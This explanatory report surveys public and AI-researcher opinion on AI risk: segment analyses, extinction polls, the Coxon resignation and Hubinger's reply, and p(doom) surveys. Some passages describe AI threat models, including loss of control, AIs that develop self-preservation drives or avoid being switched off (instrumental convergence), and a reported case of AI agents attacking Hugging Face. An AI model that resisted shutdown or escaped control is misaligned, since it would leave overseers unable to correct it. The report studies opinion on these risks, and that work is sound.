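| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about each harm; 68% distrust AI |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Least concerned; 44% more excited than concerned |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" about each harm; 79% distrust AI |

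The name "AI Ambivalent" is misleading, since this class has the fewest worries and the most excitement. It seems to combine some enthusiasts with people who don't care much either way. The analysis could hardly have found people with both high hopes and high fears, because only one of the nine questions mentioned excitement, and respondents had to weigh it against concern. The ambivalent 21% of the public in Bao and colleagues' survey would probably have been spread across the more worried classes here.

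Rafe and colleagues also had to choose the number of classes. They compared models using the Bayesian information criterion, a common measure of how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Lower scores are better, and the score fell with each added class up to seven, the most they tried. They chose four because the improvement shrank from 1,128 points for the fourth class to 686 for the fifth, and because one class in the five-class model contained only 1.5% of respondents. These reasons are sensible, but another team might have chosen a different number of classes and so described different groups of Americans.

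It is doubtful that people even belong to distinct classes in this case. The model assumes that, within a class, one answer doesn't help predict another, but for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions it did. Rafe and colleagues attribute this to questions that share an answer scale, which may be right. Gradual differences in worry could also produce this pattern if the model had divided them into ranges. Three of the four classes correspond to neighbouring points on the answer scale: somewhat, very and extremely concerned.

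Rafe and colleagues argue that the classes differ in kind as well as in degree. Their best evidence comes from a question about whether AI or people drive better. The Moderate Skeptics gave AI the lowest rating, even though two other classes were more worried about AI in general. People can evidently doubt AI's ability without being especially afraid of it. They attribute the low rating to Moderate Skeptics' unusually low trust in AI, but the table shows that both of the more worried classes distrust it more. The differences on the driving question are also small, at most about a third of a point on a four-point scale.

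Earlier work used the same labels for groups of very different sizes. In *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues sorted 2,700 American adults by the risks and benefits they saw in AI. According to Rafe and colleagues, the data came from 2020, and 33% of people were negative, 29% ambivalent, 24% "tepid", 8% ambiguous and 7% indifferent. In the 2025 comparison with scientists, 46% of the public were ambiguous. The rise from 8% probably doesn't reflect a change in opinion alone, since the later analysis used a different statistical method and had no tepid group for people with lukewarm views.

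A group's name can also depend on who else is in the sample. *AI and clinicians growing together* divides 215 clinicians in Britain and Italy into 113 "Optimists", 83 "Balanced Sceptics" and a remaining cluster of 19. The scores are relative to the average clinician in the survey. The Balanced Sceptics were close to that average, seeing slightly fewer benefits and slightly more risks, and could easily have been more favourable to AI than most of their patients.

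Two further studies show how much the answer depends on the researchers' method. In *AI-related attitude segments in Hungary*, Horváth and Molnár (2026) gave 415 people the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, which measures positive and negative attitudes separately, and found a positive, a negative and an ambivalent segment. The Angus Reid Institute's *Artificial intelligence, real concerns* divides Canadians along a single spectrum into AI Optimists (11%), Cautious Users (32%), Pessimistic Skeptics (34%) and Alarmed Critics (23%). This spectrum runs from mostly benefit to mostly risk, so it has no separate group for people who see a great deal of both.

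Still, unmixed enthusiasm is uncommon in North America in nearly every survey that could detect it. In the 2025 comparison, 4% of the public fit the positive profile. Elsewhere, 8% of American voters called AI exciting, and 11% of Canadians counted as Optimists. The exception is the large group of Complementers, but people only had to expect good economic effects to be included, and they were surveyed in 2023. Settled hostility is harder to measure. Estimates of the most negative group range from 23% to 36%, depending partly on whether people must be extremely worried to be counted.

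A class groups people who gave similar answers, and they needn't have anything else in common. Unlike the "tribes" that Justen describes, its members don't know that they belong to it and have no leaders or forums. They may not be reacting to AI in particular. The Extreme Alarm class also gave the most serious ratings to all six road hazards in the Pew survey, including speeding, drunk driving and drivers using mobile phones. Rafe and colleagues see this as a sign of an underlying worldview. A simpler possibility is that some people worry more about everything, or tend to choose the strongest answer.

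### Do the groups follow party lines?

Ipsos's finding about mixed feelings is compatible with reports that opinion on AI is becoming partisan, because a party gap is a difference between averages. Magistro and colleagues found that Substituters were more likely to be Republicans and Complementers more likely to be Democrats, and *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* describes causal beliefs as already polarising voters along party lines. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. With equal numbers from each party, someone who guessed that every Democrat and no Republican was more concerned would be right about 54% of the time, slightly better than chance.

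Party also did little to predict which of the four classes a person belonged to. Rafe and colleagues tried to predict each person's class from age, sex, education, income, party and several other characteristics. Their model scored 0.025 on a measure of fit that is 0 when such information doesn't help and approaches 1 when prediction is nearly perfect. When they analysed Republicans and Democrats separately, they found much the same four classes in each party. The clearest difference was between men and women. The odds of being in the least worried class rather than among the Concerned Pragmatists were about twice as high for men as for women.

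AI also divides Americans less than climate science does. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) used a probability sample to compare Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Political ideology predicted views of climate science much better than views of AI science. AI scientists nevertheless had the worst reputation of the three groups, mainly because people thought their work was causing unintended consequences.

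Some apparent party differences come from education and work. According to *The Politics of AI*, 30% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans frequently used AI at work in early 2026. After the researchers took education into account, the gap was no longer statistically significant. When they also compared people in the same occupations and industries, Republicans were slightly more likely to be frequent users. These figures measure use rather than opinion, but a similar correction might shrink some of the party gaps in attitudes.

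The Substituters' Republican lean was measured in November 2023 and may also be out of date, because the parties have since switched places in Pew's surveys. In Rafe and colleagues' data from August 2024, Republicans still had 20% higher odds than Democrats of being in the Extreme Alarm class rather than among the Concerned Pragmatists. Pew asks a different question, so the Substituters haven't necessarily become mostly Democratic, but party alignment on AI isn't firmly fixed, since it reversed in Pew's surveys in under three years.

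Magistro plans to use her new grant to survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months and see whether the belief types last. The surveys will show whether Substituters are becoming more common and whether their politics have changed. She would have to question the same people more than once to show whether individuals stay in the same group.

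## How common is fear of human extinction among the public?

Polls in 2026 could find that nearly three quarters of Americans fear AI might end humanity, or only about a quarter, depending on the question. People can be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely, and those who do think it likely may not count AI among the issues that matter most to them.

Four American polls show the range of public concern. Quinnipiac University and YouGov (2026) each asked how concerned people were. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), in the online magazine The Argument, reports how many registered voters thought extinction likely. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), in The Express Tribune, reports the results of a Public First poll for Politico that asked how large the risk was.

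| Poll | Date (2026) | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Released September 30 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | September 13–15 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| YouGov | March 31–April 2 | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
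| The Argument | May 29–June 3 | AI is one of my two top issues | 6% |

### Concern, likelihood and priority

The top and third rows both measure concern but differ by 28 points. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, a much weaker claim than YouGov's, that it "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In YouGov's poll 18% chose "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Among people who did give a view, 54% were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's, so the undecided account for about eight points of the gap. Some of the rest may be due to timing, since one poll was taken before a widely publicised warning and the other after it.

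Concern is also hard to measure, because it combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. A parent may be very concerned about a coach crash on a school trip and still think it extremely unlikely. People also seem to react to the specific threat named in the question. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This is slightly below the figure for AI, but it should be well above it, because anyone who fears extinction from AI or nuclear weapons should also fear it from a technology.

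Questions about likelihood vary just as much. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo. Most of them thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, about twice the share in The Argument's poll. "Destroy humanity" is looser than "go extinct", which may explain part of the difference. In the same survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 11% gave both answers. Some of them may have been thinking of humans using AI to make weapons, and others probably agreed with whatever statements they were shown.

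A condition in the question can make a survey result even harder to interpret. *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, reports that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects developers to put safeguards in place could agree without being worried. Significant harm could also fall far short of extinction.

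These questions don't measure p(doom), and people with the same p(doom) could answer them differently. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would probably call the risk significant but wouldn't call extinction likely. She would be among the 63% in Politico's poll who see at least a moderate risk, but not among the 27% in The Argument's poll. The same would be true of many AI researchers whose estimates appear in the next section.

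In Politico's poll, 17% of respondents chose "almost certain". Taken literally, that answer makes them about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. They probably don't all mean it, since few voters treat AI as a priority.

According to The Argument, 25% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't place AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction was likely and did place AI in their top two. So about 7% of the people who expected extinction gave AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These are rough estimates because the published figures are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to make very little difference to what people want politicians to work on. These voters may still care about extinction, despite the headline's claim that they "don't care". A voter who can't afford her rent may reasonably choose housing and wages as her two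 issues, and she may also doubt that any politician could prevent the catastrophe she expects.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that people feel little urgency about extinction because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find nothing in stories of extinction that connects with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more readily when the subject was unemployment, damaged relationships or mental health. They want to help campaigners mobilise the public, and think messages about extinction have failed to do so.

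Fear of extinction from AI also looks less common when people compare it with other threats. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The most common choices were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%). A list like this reminds people of threats they might not have thought of. When users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude instead described their worries about AI in their own words, 6.7% raised existential risk, though Claude's users are not representative of the public.

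### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He said both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

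Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. He wrote that his former colleagues could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. The same week, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and wrote that, without better alignment, he expected humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and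 that if that happened "most people could die".

Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so far fewer people will have read it. Axios reports that many commentators thought Hubinger had either blundered or engaged in deliberate "fear marketing", a few weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The marketing theory has some logic, since saying that a product could kill everyone implies that it is very powerful.

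But Hubinger also told potential investors that his employer had no plan for its most serious problem, which seems unlikely to help sell shares. Coxon said he was leaving the industry. Axios points out that several well-known figures in AI had given similar odds for years. All this makes a coordinated campaign unlikely, though a sincere warning may still be good for business.

In a Politico poll taken less than a week after Coxon's post, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies. If the two samples are comparable, at least roughly a quarter of Americans distrust AI leaders but think their warnings about extinction are sincere.

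### Did opinion move?

The table can't show whether fear rose after Coxon's resignation. Its two highest figures come from September and the lower ones from spring, but the questions were worded too differently to compare. Following one question over time is more reliable, and YouGov has asked about the end of the human race since 2023.

In April 2023, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, according to YouGov. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports a share of 36% in late 2024. The share then rose between March and June 2025, and was 45% by April 2026. So concern had fallen and recovered well before Coxon resigned, much like the share of Americans in Gallup's polls who say that AI does more harm than good. In the 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, 13 points more than the public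 as a whole, so ignorance of AI doesn't seem to be the main source of the fear.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, shows that an ideological gap has opened since 2023. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, moving from 45% to 44%. The comparison is only between 2023 and 2026, so it doesn't show whether liberals became more worried in September or over the preceding three years.

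Other polls are mixed. Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good got almost the same answers in September as in March. But YouGov described Americans' concerns about AI as "rising quickly" after a poll from September 18 to 21, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend in Britain following a week of warnings. Both could be right, because a person who already expected AI to do more harm than good would give Quinnipiac the same answer after becoming much more frightened.

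Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to Coxon and Hubinger, because news about rogue AI agents was appearing at the same time, including reports on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To separate the effects, a pollster would need to have questioned the same people just before and just after September 8 and asked which stories they had seen.

The September polls are more informative about what people wanted done. Asked to choose in Politico's poll, 48% said AI was already "good enough" and developers should pause, while 31% wanted them to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options: 47% preferred to slow down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many who backed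 a pause in Politico's poll might have chosen a slowdown if offered one.

In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Donald Trump saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The gap was slightly wider on support for a pause, which 58% of Harris voters backed, as did 44% of Trump voters, even though Trump had dismissed warnings of extinction.

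### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Many sceptics, particularly those who study bias and working conditions, object to talk of extinction because they think it distracts from the damage AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain.

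Participants read randomly assigned news headlines. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others described present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others emphasised benefits. Participants then answered questions about how much various risks worried them. If the sceptics were right, people who had read about extinction should have been less worried about present harms than people who hadn't.

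Headlines about catastrophe made study participants more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms. Overall, participants worried much more about present harms than about extinction. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". It also notes that Hoes called extinction "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so any bias she had would probably have favoured the sceptics. That makes the result more credible, but the conclusion is too sweeping, because the experiments are strong evidence against only one version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs.

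Sceptics are often more concerned about newspapers, legislatures and funders, which have limited attention. A survey participant can rate extinction, bias and misinformation as equally serious, but an editor has one front page and a senator has a few hours a week for AI. The experiments also tested only a handful of headlines, while the sceptics are complaining about years of coverage.

The events of September 2026 would allow a more direct test. Researchers could count articles, hearings and bills about biased software or AI-related layoffs before and after Coxon's post. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the alarm by arranging a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers". If such briefings displaced work on present harms, that would support the sceptics' case, but the briefings could equally make senators more willing to regulate AI in general.

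Even after the warnings, a Quinnipiac University poll later that month found that 52% of the public worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

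## How do AI researchers differ from the public and from one another?

AI researchers expect far more good from AI than the public does, but they share many of the public's worries. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 5,410 American adults from Pew's randomly recruited panel and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. The adults answered in August 2024 and the experts between August and October. Pew found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Because there are no reliable figures on who works in the field, Pew couldn't weight the experts' answers, which describe only those who replied.

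| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
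| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

The question about how people do their jobs covers the next 20 years but not the number of jobs. Since 73% of the experts expected AI to improve how people work and 39% expected it to reduce the number of jobs, at least 12% expected both. The experts were more pessimistic than the public about some occupations. For example, 62% of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, probably because the experts had more faith in self-driving vehicles.

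The two groups barely differ in the last three rows. O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers around the world in mid-2024. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. But researchers and the public most often picked the same three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The main exception is job losses, which highly concerned 56% of the public but only 25% of Pew's experts.

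Experts were also no more likely than the public to take a side. In both of Pew's samples, 62% were either mainly excited or mainly concerned, and the other 38% felt both equally or gave no answer. This fits Bao and colleagues' finding that scientists are more positive than the public but take a side just as rarely.

Some of the experts' optimism might reflect how many of them are men. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall share was 56%, which implies that about three quarters of the sample were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall share would have been about 50%, still roughly three times the public's 17%. Even the female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public, of whom 22% expected a positive effect.

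Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Working for a company may make people trust the industry, or people who distrust it may prefer to stay in universities.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

Anthropic compared its own employees with the American public in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). It found that 91% of employees and 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the employees thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

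According to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from August 9 to 12, 2026, and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in panel from August 11 to 23. Between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left those answers out. Among the remaining adults, 39% expected a Nobel-level discovery. If the 12% to 21% range applies to that question, the share of all adults surveyed who expected one was between 31% and 34%. The 39% figure may also be rising quite fast, since a repeat of the public survey in September found 44%.

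Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagree mainly about how it will develop. But among those who used AI at work, 59% of the staff said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the public. This may be because AI is unusually good at programming, or because the staff are unusually good at using it. The staff also chose to join an AI company and benefit if it succeeds, which could make them more inclined to believe in its products.

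The staff's answers don't make them enthusiasts, because an employee who expects Nobel-level discoveries by 2030 could also expect AI to kill everyone by 2035. Evan Hubinger's public reply to Jacob Coxon showed that at least one senior employee thinks this quite possible. Among both Anthropic's staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, to about the same degree. On this basis, Anthropic's staff probably expect more unemployment than the public does. Pew's experts, drawn from conferences in 2024, were less worried about jobs than the public, so their views may be rather different from those of AI experts at a frontier company in 2026.

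The public also expects AI to have more than a slight effect. Anthropic entered each person's answers into a model of the economy, which gave annual growth in 2030 of 17.1% for the median member of staff and 5.4% for the median adult, roughly double the usual American rate. Respondents didn't forecast growth themselves, though, and another model could produce quite different numbers from the same answers.

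### How likely do researchers think a catastrophe is?

Individual researchers' estimates of p(doom) range from below 1%, according to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99%, according to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They asked about catastrophe in four ways. Nearly everyone answered a general question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) by dividing 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Each person also received one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction or "similarly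 permanent and severe disempowerment".

| What respondents gave a probability for | Number | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as extinction, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19% |

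At least 10% was the answer given by 38% of respondents to the general question and by between 41% and 51% to the others. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

The last row should not have the highest figure of the three questions about extinction or disempowerment with a long time limit or none. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances by any route. Yet the median for the question about losing control was twice as high. Naming a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Many people also give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small change in opinion can double the median.

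Other questions in the survey show the same sensitivity. Researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected every occupation to become fully automatable only by 2116, although these are nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment where college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Graduates who had first seen the odds of some very unlikely events gave much lower figures. The researchers' 5% is therefore not a measurement of the risk, though it does show that many of them take extinction seriously.

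Most respondents also gave some weight to both extremes. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. The optimists who gave this answer made up about a third of all respondents and more than half of those who put the chance that high. A journalist could present the same researcher as an enthusiast or a doomer, depending on which answer they quoted.

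Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers came to expect faster progress but did not become more pessimistic. The year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median probability of extinction stayed at 5%, and the share of researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The 2023 survey covered researchers from more conferences, but those from the two original conferences answered much like the rest.

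### Was the question biased?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), objected that many of the survey's questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. He pointed out that for some questions, respondents had to assume high-level machine intelligence would exist, which many researchers doubt. A researcher who doubts this could therefore give an answer much higher than her overall p(doom).

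This is a fair criticism of the general question, but it can't explain the survey's highest means, which came from the questions specifically about extinction. Those questions didn't include the assumption. The format may matter more. On the general question, respondents had to divide 100% between good and bad outcomes, while on the others they estimated the probability of one named catastrophe.

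O'Donovan and colleagues go further and object to treating AI researchers as people with privileged knowledge of the future. They note that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, focuses on existential risk, and they think asking for probabilities conceals how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. The published results do show considerable variety, and some researchers gave weight to both extremes. But asking only about extinction does restrict the discussion to that danger.

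Their own survey instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers into about 50 categories, of which these are a few:

| Main worry | Share |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. They stress that only 3% put existential risk first, but that figure depends partly on how they drew the categories. Adding the categories "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "disempowerment" and "safety" could raise it to as much as 12%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. The "malicious use" category could also include someone using AI to design a deadly virus.

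### Why 5% and 3% can both be right

A researcher can think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and still worry most about misuse. She might think it almost certain that criminals will use AI for fraud, and very likely that governments will use it to spy on their citizens. She might name fraud as her main worry because she sees it already happening, or because she thinks she can do something about it. If a survey question allowed only one worry and every researcher ranked extinction second, nobody would name it.

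The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, whose median estimate for the chance of extinction was 5%, also worried a great deal about misuse, much like those who answered the open question. When asked how much concern various dangers deserved over the next 30 years, 86% said false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern. The share was 79% for manipulation of public opinion and 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

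Open questions show which dangers come to mind first, but defenders of probability questions can reply that the answers leave out fears about unlikely events. Engineers at a chemical plant might mostly name minor injuries as their main worry, but a regulator would still want to know if they put the chance of an explosion at 5%. Probability questions show whether people dismiss a danger once someone mentions it, though people who give a number when asked would not necessarily have raised the subject themselves.

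Many researchers disagree mainly over whether AI will ever become so capable. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5%, compared with 1% of those who didn't), but also to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Those who disagreed were more likely to name hype (10%, compared with 2%). This fits Morris's map, where an expectation of rapid progress is common to Hype and Doom but not Denial. However, the survey didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had different things in mind.

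O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 AAAI members, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could hold this view and still think AGI is inevitable if they expect a new approach to succeed.

Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should advance. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 38% said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 35% chose slower progress and 27% the current speed. The public is less evenly divided, since nearly two thirds of Americans in 2026 thought AI was moving too fast. Researchers may have changed their minds since 2023, however. They agreed more about safety research, which 70% said society should give higher priority.

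### How recruitment, response rates and dates affect the answers

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates of the risk. In a survey of 59 AI safety leaders in February 2026, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. Only about one in ten researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey gave a probability that high for extremely bad outcomes. Safety leaders know the arguments about catastrophe better than most researchers, but many of them probably chose this work because they were already worried. Their median describes what Justen would call the AI safety tribe, but it is a poor guide to the views of AI researchers in general.

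An even more selective audience gave a higher figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a question adapted from the 2023 researcher survey at a public event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the range of 40–60%. The adapted question added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and AI had advanced considerably since the earlier survey. Any of these differences could have raised the answers, but the most important is probably that these people had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject.

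The large surveys have a less obvious recruitment problem, which is that most of the researchers they contacted did not reply. Grace and colleagues heard from 15%. If about 40% of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more, they are only about 6% of everyone contacted, and nobody knows what the other 85% think. O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6%, so their 3.4% figure is equally uncertain as an estimate for the whole field.

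Grace and colleagues did more to attract people with no special interest in the subject. They described the survey only vaguely in their invitations, and offered $50 after a pilot showed that payment substantially increased replies. They also looked for signs that their respondents were unusual and found no large effect. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment. Because 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations, they heard relatively little from the companies building the most powerful systems.

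Both surveys also predate the AI agents and warnings that dominated the news in 2026. Researchers answered them in October 2023 and in June and July 2024. Their estimates may have risen since then, but a comparison with the 59 safety leaders can't show this, because the leaders were a very different group.

### Controllable tools or uncontrollable agents?

Field tried to find out why experts disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated how well they knew various concepts, then how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Field defined AGI as AI that does better research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists.

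He found that beliefs tended to cluster into two views. People with the "controllable tool" view thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

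These are clusters of beliefs rather than of people. Such correlations can appear even if most respondents are somewhere in the middle, and Field's map of the beliefs includes correlations as low as 0.25, which is fairly weak. His percentages show that many experts don't fit either view neatly. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think the danger is exaggerated but still worth studying.

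Experts who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less about it. One concept they were asked about was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

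The difference looks larger for "scalable oversight", methods of supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew the concept, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only 20 to 25 people can have known it, and several of them were probably safety researchers. The published averages suggest that seven safety researchers rated the statements and that none agreed with this one. If all seven knew the concept, excluding them would raise the 15% to just over 20%. Most of the seven came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, so they may not be typical even of safety researchers.

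Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. That may be so, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary. A researcher who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to look up "scalable oversight". Friends and colleagues could also influence both what researchers read and what they fear. The same explanations could apply to Grace and colleagues' finding that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates.

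In the same survey, the most concerned experts knew slightly less about practical machine learning. A sceptic could argue that perhaps they worry because they don't understand how the systems work, but this is no better supported than the claim that sceptics are ignorant of safety research.

One part of the study could test whether learning about the risks makes people more concerned. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey. A few minutes' reading is also a weak test of what months of study might do. To find out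 whether young researchers become worried before or after they read about AI safety, someone would need to follow them for several years.

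## Which workers favour AI, and does using it win people over?

Europeans who use generative AI are less likely than non-users to see it as a threat to their jobs. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports on a YouGov survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight countries in spring 2025. In Britain, 48% of non-users saw generative AI as a threat to their job security, compared with 21% of users. The gap was smaller in Hungary, at 29% and 16%. Across the eight countries, the divide between users and non-users was wider than any other. Florian Stoeckel, who led the study, and his colleagues suggest that familiarity may reduce fear, but say this needs more research.

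About a third of respondents called AI both a threat and an opportunity. The 21% excludes them, so some users who seem reassured may be ambivalent.

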